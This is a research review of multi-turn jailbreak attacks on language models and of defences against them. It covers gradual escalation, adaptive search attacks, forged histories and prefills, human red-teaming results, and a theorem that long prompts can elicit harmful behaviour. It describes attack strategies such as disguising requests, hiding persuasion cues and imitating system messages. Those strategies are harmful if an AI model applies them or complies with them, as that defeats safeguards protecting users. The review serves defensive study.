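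Attacks that adapt to a model's replies still succeed against recent models. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested 159 harmful requests with X-Teaming, a program that uses several models to plan, write and revise attacks. Within five turns, it succeeded on 14% of requests with GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 47% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers continued for up to five more turns, using the best method they found, the success rates rose to 34%, 43% and 64%.

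### Is consistency doing the work?

A longer conversation gives the attacker more tries and more room to disguise the purpose of a request, as well as a record of the model's concessions. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) with raising the question of whether the attacker needs the history at all.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's results show that the conversation history matters for some models. GPT-4o mini received the same last message once with the history and once without it, so extra tries can't explain the rise from 0.7% to 33.5%. The history may have disguised the request. In the template for illegal activities, the user first asks about penalties and past prosecutions and claims a relevant job, which makes the last question look like research. The history thus changes what the model can infer about the user as well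 as what the assistant has done. Keeping the user's messages and replacing the assistant's replies with neutral text would have separated the two effects, but Kumarappan and Mujoo did not try this.

On offensive content, the conversation history lowered the success rate for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. An explanation based on consistency may still fit this result, because a tendency to keep to earlier statements helps the attacker only when those statements support what the attacker wants. In the script, the user asks what it means to defend some offensive belief and then repeatedly expresses confusion. If the model's explanations criticised the belief, staying consistent with them would mean declining to defend it.

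Wei and colleagues asked how much of a successful attack an attacker could throw away afterwards. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation, removed some from the beginning, and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the target model wrote fresh replies. If the original attack reached a score of $v$ and the last $k$ messages alone reach $\tilde{v}_k$, the effective horizon is

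$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For attacks of three or more turns, the horizon averaged between 50% and 60% of the original length. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

Much of the build-up is therefore unnecessary once the attacker knows what to ask. Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones. The early turns would then be a form of search rather than a way of committing the model to anything. But five-turn attacks still needed two or three messages on average, so the conversation history may also have a real effect.

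Luck also affects the measure, because every shortened version gets its own chance to succeed and the horizon is the length of the shortest one that does. Suppose the history made no difference and each version had a 20% chance of working, with one try per version. The average horizon for five-turn attacks that worked again at any length would then be 51% of the original length. Wei and colleagues measured the same average in their largest test, so the average alone can't show how much the history contributes. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates.

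Their second experiment began with X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns. Continuing from the whole failed conversation raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on average. Restarting from the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points, and also removing unneeded earlier messages raised it by 17 points. If each cooperative exchange made the model more likely to comply, removing exchanges should have made the attacks less successful. But a failed attack may also contain refusals and cautious replies, and a model that keeps to its earlier statements would keep to those too.

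Another reason for doubt is that a "multi-turn" attack can score highly without escalating gradually. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over up to five turns. The attacker succeeded 87% of the time on average against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But on each model, the median successful attack worked on the first turn, before the model had conceded anything. The training rewarded early success, which favored skipping the build-up when possible.

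### Tries and judges

The most systematic comparison is *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which runs five published attacks under the same conditions. With a generous budget, each attack could use its original settings and up to 50 exchanges. With a tight budget, it had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn and could not start over. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges all agreed. The table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

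| Attack | Own judge, generous budget | Own judge, tight budget | Three judges, generous budget | Three judges, tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Foot-in-the-door (2025) | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Some attacks owe much of their success to extra tries. ActorBreaker, which switches to a new approach when one fails, loses more than half of its score on the tight budget. Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door attack, which rely most on small steps, lose little or nothing. This is evidence that escalation does more than give an attacker extra tries, although the tight budget still allows some retries.

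The judges made an even larger difference. The foot-in-the-door attack's success rate falls from 87% to 18% when all three judges must agree that an answer is harmful, so most of its successes were answers that at least one judge did not accept as harmful. The lower figure may be too low, because a single judge that misses harmful answers can pull it down. Judges can fail badly, as Song and colleagues found when they compared two automated ones with human raters. On answers from a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed with the human ratings 77% of the time, while a general-purpose GPT model agreed only 13% of the time. On answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the GPT judge agreed 91% of the time and Llama Guard 79%.

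Under the strict conditions, Crescendo still succeeded on 67% of requests with GPT-4o, but only 18% with GPT-5. Its main strength seems to be writing each message in response to the model's last reply. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced this part of Crescendo with the corresponding part of other attacks, its success rate dropped substantially. When they combined this part with X-Teaming's methods for revising messages and deciding when to start again, the resulting attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models, so escalation and repeated search reinforce each other.

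The experiments support a modest role for consistency in gradual escalation. An earlier concession makes some models more likely to comply, but disguising the request, adapting to the model's replies and trying repeatedly also contribute, and nobody has cleanly measured how much each factor matters. Training a model to be less influenced by its earlier replies would therefore solve only part of the problem. The model would also have to recognise when a conversation is moving towards a harmful request.

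### Deciding where the refusal belongs

The first training sets of this kind paired attack conversations with safe replies. Miah and colleagues name X-Guard, from the team behind X-Teaming, and Red-Queen-Guard as models trained this way. The training changes the assistant itself, not a separate filter, despite the word "guard" in the names. Miah and colleagues argue that such models learn what attack conversations look like without learning to work out what the user wants, and so also refuse harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

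Their own training starts with 300 harmful goals from two public collections, 120 of which they set aside for testing. They ran five automated attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, with two models as attackers and three as targets, producing 4,000 conversations. Using several targets matters because an attacker writes different messages to a model that complies early than to one that resists.

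The researchers then cut each conversation into overlapping excerpts. A five-turn conversation yields five excerpts, one ending at each user message. For every excerpt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an analysis and rated the conversation so far from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful). A rating of 1 or 2 calls for a normal answer, 3 for a cautious one, and 4 or 5 for a refusal. If the rating called for a refusal, they replaced the target's original reply with one. Otherwise they kept the original reply.

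In the password example, the questions about why an assistant might hold a secret and what makes a password memorable would get ordinary answers. A question about whether this password is an ordinary word might get a cautious answer, and a request for its first letter would get a refusal. This teaches the model that the early answers were acceptable and do not oblige it to give the next one. The later excerpts appear to keep the target's original replies. If so, training also teaches the model to refuse after it has already said too much, much as recovery training teaches it to change course partway through a reply.

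The trained model writes a short analysis before each answer. It lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, flattery or a claim of authority. Then it sets out the strongest case that the user means well and the strongest case that the user does not, and scores both. Miah and colleagues included both cases because a model that settles on one view of the user too early tends to use its reasoning to justify that view.

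The rest of the data consists of harmless conversations, 2,400 on ordinary subjects and 600 on sensitive ones. The researchers built the sensitive set from single questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, adding up to three earlier exchanges that lead towards each question step by step. A user might ask what makes a password weak, then how thieves guess passwords, and then how to tell whether their own has leaked. These examples keep the model from lowering its loss simply by refusing whenever a conversation moves towards a sensitive subject, so it has to tell a harmless progression from a harmful one.

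Training has two stages. In the first, the model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitates the written analyses and answers. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for accurate ratings, for naming the right signs of manipulation, and above all for giving an answer that suits the situation. The sensitive conversations enter at this stage, mixed with attacks and ordinary chats in every batch. If $d$ is the model's rating minus the correct one, the reward for the rating is

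$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & d = 0 \\ -0.2 & d = 1 \\ -0.4 & d = -1 \\ -1 & |d| \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

The reward penalises underestimating the danger by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by one point. It penalises larger errors equally in both directions, and a separate part of the reward penalises flat refusals when the user deserved an answer. A model therefore can't score well by rating everything as dangerous.

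### How much the training helps

The seven attacks had an average success rate of 14.5% against this defence and 31.4% against the best of six others. Those six included X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, so the average against each of them must have been at least 31.4% in this comparison. The new model was also the most resistant of those tested to six of the seven attacks, and it still answered 93% of harmless requests in tests of over-refusal.

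The improvement is too large to dismiss, and the attacks used goals that were not in the training. But five of the seven attack programs had also supplied training conversations, so for those five the test is closer to the middle standard of removal than to the strictest one. The other two were the 2025 foot-in-the-door attack and a newer program. The average also depends on each attack's own judge, and *MT-JailBench* shows that some of those judges are lenient. Leniency should inflate the figures both before and after training, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

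It is harder to say which part of the method provides the protection, because the written analysis, the cautious middle option and the reinforcement learning were all combined with the training conversations. The weaker results of X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard suggest that attack conversations with safe endings are not enough by themselves, but those models also differed in their data. Even if a model reasons about manipulation, an attacker who knows which signs it looks for can try to hide them. Two of the Wharton researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. To create time pressure without arousing suspicion, the researchers buried a countdown in a long list of dull technical details.

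The excerpts leave a gap because each one starts at the beginning of a conversation and stops early. Wei and colleagues dropped the beginning of attack conversations, kept the end, and found that many attacks still worked. A conversation shortened this way shows fewer signs of gradual escalation, since most of the escalation is gone. It may also be easier to refuse, because less context disguises the harmful request. Adding shortened attacks to the training data would take little effort, and testing the trained model on them would show whether it recognises the harmful request itself or only the escalation leading up to it.

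### Watching the conversation from outside

A company that hosts a model can leave the assistant as it is and train a second model to watch. TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues introduced in *One Turn Too Late* (2026), decides at every turn whether to let the conversation pass or block it. Its training gives each decision a reward. In the original version, a decision at turn $i$ of a conversation with $T$ turns learns from its own reward and all later ones:

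$$A_i = \sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j.$$

This seems natural for gradual escalation, where an early mistake may matter only several turns later. Wei and colleagues tested whether it is necessary by cutting the sum off after $K$ further turns. With TurnGate's usual threshold for blocking, longer sums gave better results. But the difference almost disappeared once they chose the best threshold for each version on separate data, even for $K = 0$, where each decision was trained only on its own reward. Across all versions, a combined measure of missed attacks and false or premature blocks had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

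This shows that a label for each turn can be enough to train on, which is also how Miah and colleagues trained their assistant. It does not show that history is irrelevant to spotting an attack, because the guard still read the whole conversation in every version. The test also used recorded conversations, so the attacker could not rephrase and try again after being blocked, as a real attacker would.

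Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a simpler check, pretext stripping, in which the safety system looks at the latest message without the conversation before it. On GPT-4o mini, this would remove most of the advantage attackers gained from conversation history in the illegal-activities category. It would do little against offensive content, where the last message alone succeeded 88% of the time. It would also miss a final "yes", which means nothing without the earlier messages.

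Defences of both kinds also work better on some subjects than others. Song and colleagues tested two earlier defences, X-Boundary, which changes how the assistant represents harmful requests internally, and NBF-LLM, which filters the conversation from outside. Both reduced the attacks' overall success but were much less effective against several categories of harm. An average such as 14.5% can hide the same unevenness, which matters because an attacker interested in one subject cares only about the rate for that subject.

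## Does the protection hold against attacks the training did not include?

Training often protects a model against new attacks that resemble the ones it was trained on, but much less often against an attacker who adjusts to the defence. In 2024, human testers got harmful answers from models that had resisted nearly every automated attack. In 2025, researchers from several AI companies got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A theorem from 2023 suggests that no amount of training could fully protect a model against such attackers, but its assumptions might not hold for a model trained in the right way.

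### What a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test uses attacks written without this defence in mind. Suppose a trained model gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations of a given kind. A test of 200 such conversations then has an 82% chance of finding no harmful answers. An attacker can keep trying beyond those 200, learn from each reply and reuse whatever works.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests of defences that involve no training. Across two models, an adaptive attacker with ten attempts succeeded 8 to 40 percentage points more often than attacks in the fixed test. On one model, two defences ranked in opposite order under the two tests, so a developer relying on the fixed test could have chosen the wrong one. Even the best defence failed on 45% of harmful requests with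 one model and 12% with the other. On the Qwen model, most of the increase in successful attacks came from the extra attempts, not from reading the model's replies.

### People against four trained defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used experienced testers to attack four defences built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The testers worked in an ordinary chat window, so they could hold a long conversation but couldn't forge the model's replies or add a prefill. Each of 240 harmful requests went first to one tester, who had 30 minutes to get an answer. A second tester started afresh if the first got only part of an answer, and another tester started afresh if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o made the final check.

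| Defence | What the training does | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (representation rerouting) | Changes the model's internal activity on harmful content so that it no longer leads to a harmful answer | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT (latent adversarial training) | Teaches refusal while disturbing the internal activity in ways that provoke harmful answers | 75.4% | 10.0% |
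| DERTA | Teaches the model to refuse from later points in a harmful reply | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | Alters internal representations, as RR does, in a closed commercial model | 70.4% | 0% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked. Each attack used a single message. CYGNET's zero comes from its developers' own tests, which covered fewer kinds of attack.

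Li and colleagues summarise their result as human attackers succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. This describes CYGNET well, and also LAT if each automated attack is counted separately. It fits the other two defences less well, because RR held up better against people and DERTA also did badly against the automated attacks. DERTA matters most here because it closely resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used against prefills. Training DERTA to abandon a harmful reply didn't protect it from people who attacked over several turns of conversation.

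The study doesn't show how much of the testers' success came from escalating gradually. People differ from programs in ingenuity as well as in the number of messages they send. About 92% of the successful attacks on these four models took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to stop after one. Some led the model through a series of innocent-looking steps, while others hid the request among symbols or asked for an unusual format. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as directly comparable with those of automated attacks.

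They published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, for other researchers to use. According to *AMT-X* (2026), automated attackers that hold whole conversations have since matched human testers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, attributes the success of multi-turn attacks partly to safety training data that consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. If so, training on whole conversations should help, as it did for Miah and colleagues' model.

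### Attacks designed around the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences with attacks that they adjusted to each one. Their programs repeatedly generated a batch of prompts, scored the replies, and used the most promising prompts to write the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning updated the model that wrote the prompts. In another, a language model suggested variations on the best prompts so far. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

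Three of the 12 relied on training the model against existing attacks. Circuit Breakers, which Li and colleagues tested as RR, targets jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate was 2% on a fixed test and 96% under the search attack. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on these defences imitated system messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker largely by style.

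Circuit Breakers had already failed an earlier test, described in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Two researchers made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, and it then succeeded every time on both released models. That attack manipulates the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, so it needs access to the weights, whereas the attack by Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text.

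They compare these failures with earlier ones in image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against attackers who adapted. The training that worked searched for new attacks during training, as the min-max formula requires, and it protected only against the kinds of attack that the search covered. Most training on consistency-exploiting attacks has used fixed sets, like the image-classifier training that failed.

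But searching for attacks during training isn't enough by itself. Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, fine-tunes a prompt-injection detector with a min-max objective of this kind. Its developers had reported that it caught almost every attack. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case, using prompts that subtly redefined the task the model was supposed to do. These prompts probably lay outside the set $A$ searched during training.

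None of these defences was trained specifically on consistency-exploiting attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about such attacks. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. But attacks could also succeed without that much computing power. On a selected set of cases, the people in the competition collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time.

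### Does protection against one attack carry over to another?

The four forms of consistency-exploiting attack have enough in common that a defence against one might help against the others. The most direct evidence comes from *J-Anchor*, the run-time defence that restores a model's tendency to refuse during a prefill. It reduced the success rate of Crescendo, which escalates requests gradually, from 28% to 7%. When the attacker combined Crescendo with a long prefill, the success rate fell from 89% to 14%. PAIR, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a request until it works, still succeeded 21% of the time against the defence.

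This suggests that prefills and escalation both weaken the same internal signal. It doesn't show that training a model against one makes it resist the other, because *J-Anchor* involves no training. The researchers also say the experiment tests transfer, not attacks adapted to the defence. DERTA, a trained defence, did much worse against human testers who could change their approach after every reply.

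Other defences also give some protection against attacks they do not target. *Snare* (2026) fine-tunes a model against strings of odd characters found by computer search. The table also shows the effect of X-Boundary, a fine-tuned defence, on the conversations that Song and colleagues collected.

| Defence | Attack used in the test | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
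| *Snare* | Prompts that people wrote | 38% | 4% |
| *Snare* | Requests that a program split up and reworded | 41% | 8% |
| *Snare* | Requests that a model rewrote repeatedly | 17% | 6% |
| X-Boundary | New escalating conversations, one try | 62% | 18% |

Each row shows a real improvement, but rows from different papers aren't comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. The 18% rate for X-Boundary covers only a single try, with conversations that nobody had adapted to X-Boundary.

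Protection may carry over to new attacks even if the training includes no attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which parts of a network to strengthen or weaken so that the model rejects harmful requests. With training only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when the training also included two families of jailbreak. The training presumably made the model better at recognising a harmful request underneath a disguise. That would help less against a forged history, where the last message may be a harmless "yes", or against a prefill, which leaves the request undisguised and gets past the refusal. Gautam and colleagues likewise found that training on disguised prompts was a poor substitute for training on prefills.

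Training on whole conversations seems to help against single-message attacks too. Miah and colleagues tested their model against AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that generates its own single-message attack strategies, and found that the protection held. Their training recipe also gave similar results on a second family of models. These results are encouraging, since a defence that had only learned to recognise long escalations should have failed against a single-message attack. However, AutoDAN-Turbo is a general-purpose attack, and no published test as severe as that of Nasr and colleagues seems to exist for a model trained on many-shot prompts, prefills or whole conversations.

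Attacks also carry over between models, so an attacker can practise on one model and then attack another. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacking model against two open models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The attacking model succeeded on 86% of first tries against those two and on 90% against a Qwen model it had never practised on. *SoK* compared many attacks and found that the one that transferred best, at about 43%, exploits the way models continue from an agreeable opening word. Limiting how often people can query a model therefore doesn't fully prevent them from preparing an attack on it.

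### A theorem about long prompts

Experiments on particular defences cannot show that every defence must fail, so Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) looked for a proof. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* shows that if safety training leaves any chance that a model will behave in a distinct harmful way, some sufficiently long prompt will bring out that behaviour.

They treat the model as a probability distribution $P$ over whole texts. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and $B_P(s)$ is the average score of the model's next sentence after the prompt $s$. The main assumption is that the model is a mixture of a harmful component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

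$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+, \qquad w > 0.$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the harmful component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes $w$ small.

The harmful component must also be reliably harmful, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. And its text must stay distinguishable from the well-behaved component's text, however long the text gets:

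$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] > \beta.$$

On average, each new sentence from the harmful component provides more than a fixed amount $\beta$ of evidence about which component wrote it.

Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt $s$ with $B_P(s) < \gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

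$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof starts by drawing $n$ sentences from the harmful component. Each adds more than $\beta$ on average to $\log\,[P_-(s)/P_+(s)]$, so the expected total is more than $\beta n$. At least one $n$-sentence text must have a total at least as large as the expected total, and the attacker uses that text as the prompt. For this prompt, $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is less than $e^{-\beta n}$.

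The prompt then changes the balance between the components in the same way as the examples in the Bayesian account of many-shot attacks. After it, the odds in favour of the harmful component are $w P_-(s)$ to $(1-w) P_+(s)$. As these odds grow, the model's behaviour approaches that of the harmful component:

$$\big|B_P(s) - B_{P_-}(s)\big| \le 2\cdot\frac{1-w}{w}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}.$$

With the length given above, $e^{-\beta n}$ equals $w\varepsilon/4$. The right-hand side is then less than $\varepsilon$, and since the harmful component scores at most $\gamma$, the model scores less than $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

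### How long is long enough?

The prompts in the theorem can be short. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a real model's components, so they used stand-ins from Meta's Llama family, comparing an ordinary chat model with a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They estimated $\log(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20, which would put the weight $w$ between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences.

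In their experiments, a few sentences from the badly behaved copy were enough to make the chat version of Llama 2 13B behave badly. But the behaviours were traits and opinions, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration. Developers probably train models much harder against helping with weapons.

Because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of $w$, making the harmful component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences if $\beta$ is 5. Safety training might even help the attacker, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in a model without safety training, which suggests that the training makes harmful behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If training triples $\log(1/w)$ and raises $\beta$ fivefold, the attacker needs a shorter prompt.

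A version of the proof also covers conversations, under further assumptions. Early in a conversation the model's replies are mostly well behaved, and each one is evidence for the well-behaved component. To outweigh that evidence, the attacker needs more text than a single prompt would require, and the extra amount grows roughly in proportion to how much the model has written. A model's consistency with its earlier statements therefore helps the defender as long as those statements are safe. An attacker who can forge the earlier replies doesn't need the extra text, and gradual escalation reduces the amount needed by drawing out replies that already lean towards compliance.

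### Do real models meet the assumptions?

Any model can be split mathematically into two components. Wolf and colleagues suggest doing this by grouping the sources of its training text into well-behaved and badly behaved ones. It is harder to meet the requirement that one component stay harmful after every prompt and keep a fixed weight over texts of every length.

The short summary of the theorem, that prompts can elicit any behaviour left with some probability, is too broad. If a model produces a harmful sentence 1% of the time at every step, whatever came before, no prompt can make harmful behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the model contains no persistently harmful component. A run of ten harmful sentences has a probability of $0.01^{10}$, or one in $10^{20}$, and the probability of longer runs eventually falls below any fixed $w$.

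Recovery training aims to produce roughly this kind of model, since it teaches the model to turn back at any point in a harmful reply. If the flat slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured, or a high enough floor in the many-shot power law, continued at every length, that would also be a sign that the theorem's assumptions had failed.

The evidence from each sentence might also shrink as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the theorem still holds if the evidence shrinks as a power law. But if each sentence provided half as much evidence as the one before, starting from 5, the total would never exceed 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the smaller of their estimates for $\log(1/w)$, an attacker needs about 22. Measurements of many-shot attacks show diminishing returns, but the decline is usually slower than that.

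If a model were doing Bayesian inference on examples whose order doesn't matter, letting it generate further examples itself should not, on average, shift its predictions. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found violations of this rule in three experiments. The result is another reason to doubt the simple picture, in which each example is an independent draw from one of a few fixed sources. It doesn't refute the theorem, which allows components in which each sentence depends on the ones before it.

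Some evidence also supports the theorem. In the small models that Arora and colleagues trained, enough examples in the prompt brought back a behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. This would be expected if training lowers the weight of a behaviour without removing it.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. They prove that jailbreaks can't be prevented under their assumptions. One assumption is that safety training doesn't eliminate the harmful answers a model learned earlier, so they assume much of what a defender would dispute.

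Su and colleagues also propose a change to training that would, in an ideal case, give such answers a probability of zero. In practice, the best version reduced the average success rate across 11 kinds of test on one set of harmful requests from 42% to 37%. Removing the knowledge itself has proved difficult too. Li and colleagues' testers tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had gone through "unlearning", a kind of training meant to delete such knowledge, and succeeded more often than six automated attacks combined. These results suggest it is reasonable to assume that the methods tried so far leave something harmful in the model, though they don't prove that removal is impossible.

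### What the theorem rules out

A finite context window limits the theorem in principle, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that capping prompt length could be a guardrail. Their own estimates imply that it would be a weak one, because a million-token window holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, far more than the seven an attack would need. The limit matters more if evidence accumulates slowly, as it does in real many-shot attacks. Delaying the attack can then be enough if it pushes the necessary prompt length beyond the window.

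There is also some theoretical reason to hope that training can still protect models as their context windows get longer. Fu and colleagues proved a bound under which defending against attacks 100 times longer would require training on attacks only ten times longer. It is unknown whether this also holds for invented conversations, not just for strings of characters.

The theorem implies only that some successful prompt exists, so a model could meet the lowest standard of removal, which is that known attacks fail. It could refuse every attack in its training set and still be vulnerable to that prompt.

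Under this result, adversarial training could also work against unseen attacks of the same kind if they are short enough. But with an extra assumption about how much the evidence varies, Wolf and colleagues proved that most sufficiently long texts drawn from the harmful component will work as attacks, so an attacker wouldn't have to find a rare one. A test on new prompts of the same length as the training prompts could miss this weakness.

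The strictest standard is that no attack of a given kind works better than the plain request. A model can't meet it if it satisfies the theorem's assumptions and accepts prompts of the necessary length. A model that did meet it would therefore not be the kind of mixture the theorem describes. Wolf and colleagues have shown that making harmful behaviour rarer is not enough to meet this standard, but they haven't shown that training can't change how a model responds to a long record of harmful behaviour.

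## What does the training cost in usefulness?

Attackers exploit a model's tendency to treat earlier text as a guide to what should come next, but ordinary users rely on the same tendency. A shop owner who pastes in three product descriptions and asks for a fourth wants the model to match their length and tone. A student who asks for a Spanish tutor that never switches to English wants it to still be speaking Spanish an hour later. A programmer who spends an afternoon building a website with a model needs it to keep the names and design choices from the first ten minutes.

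Training a model against attacks that exploit this tendency may make it over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The model may also become worse at in-context learning, and so at copying the shop owner's style. Its general ability may fall in subjects unrelated to safety. The training also takes computing time, and some defences add computation to every reply. Few studies measure all four effects, so a method can seem to do little harm because its developers didn't test the ability it damaged.

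### How over-refusal tests work

Over-refusal tests consist mainly of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. XSTest also includes 200 requests that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench is similar but has about 80,000 harmless requests that language models generated.

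Researchers usually use a second language model, the judge, to classify replies as refusals or answers. Half-answers are hard to classify. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, checked 104 of their judge's classifications by hand and agreed with 79% of them. They had picked hard cases, where the judge had rated the replies of two similar models differently, so its accuracy on ordinary cases should be higher. But the judge only detected refusals, so a vague or useless answer still counted as an answer.

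### Two ways to make a model ignore a disguise

Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training, which Gautam and colleagues used against prefills, to disguised requests. Here the consistency is between the model's responses to two prompts, not between its reply and its earlier statements. If the model refuses a plain harmful request but complies when the same request appears inside a role-play, they train it to answer the role-play with its own refusal of the plain request.

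They did this in two ways. The output-level method, which James Chua and colleagues had developed earlier to reduce bias, trains the model to write the same words. It minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{disguised}}), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}}),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training and $y$ is the reply that the original model gave to the plain request. The activation-level method, which was new, ignores the reply and trains the model to have the same internal activity while it reads the request:

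$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{disguised}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ in layer $l$. The average covers every layer but only the final tokens that the two prompts share, because early attempts to match all positions made the model behave erratically.

Before training anything this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. When they copied a small Gemma model's internal activity from the plain question into the prompt with the suggestion, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

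Both methods take their training targets from the model itself. Developers often reuse old collections of refusals, but these may follow outdated rules about what to refuse, and answers from an older model may be worse than the current model's.

### The cost on Gemini

For jailbreaks, the researchers disguised harmful requests by using role-play, adding text before or after them, or burying them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept the cases where the original model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then tested the models on requests from other collections, using both familiar and new disguises.

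The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its private reasoning switched off. The attacks come from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the harmless requests that look harmful come from XSTest and part of WildJailbreak.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
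| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusals from an older Gemini | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Preference training used the same refusals as the output-level method and also pushed the model away from its harmful replies.

Output-level training cut the attack success rate, averaged over the two attack tests, from 57.5% to 5.7%, but the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 93.8% to 75.5%. With the activation-level method, the averages were 38.1% for attack success and 88.3% for harmless requests answered, so it reduced usefulness less but gave much weaker protection. Using both methods together gave almost the same result as output-level training alone.

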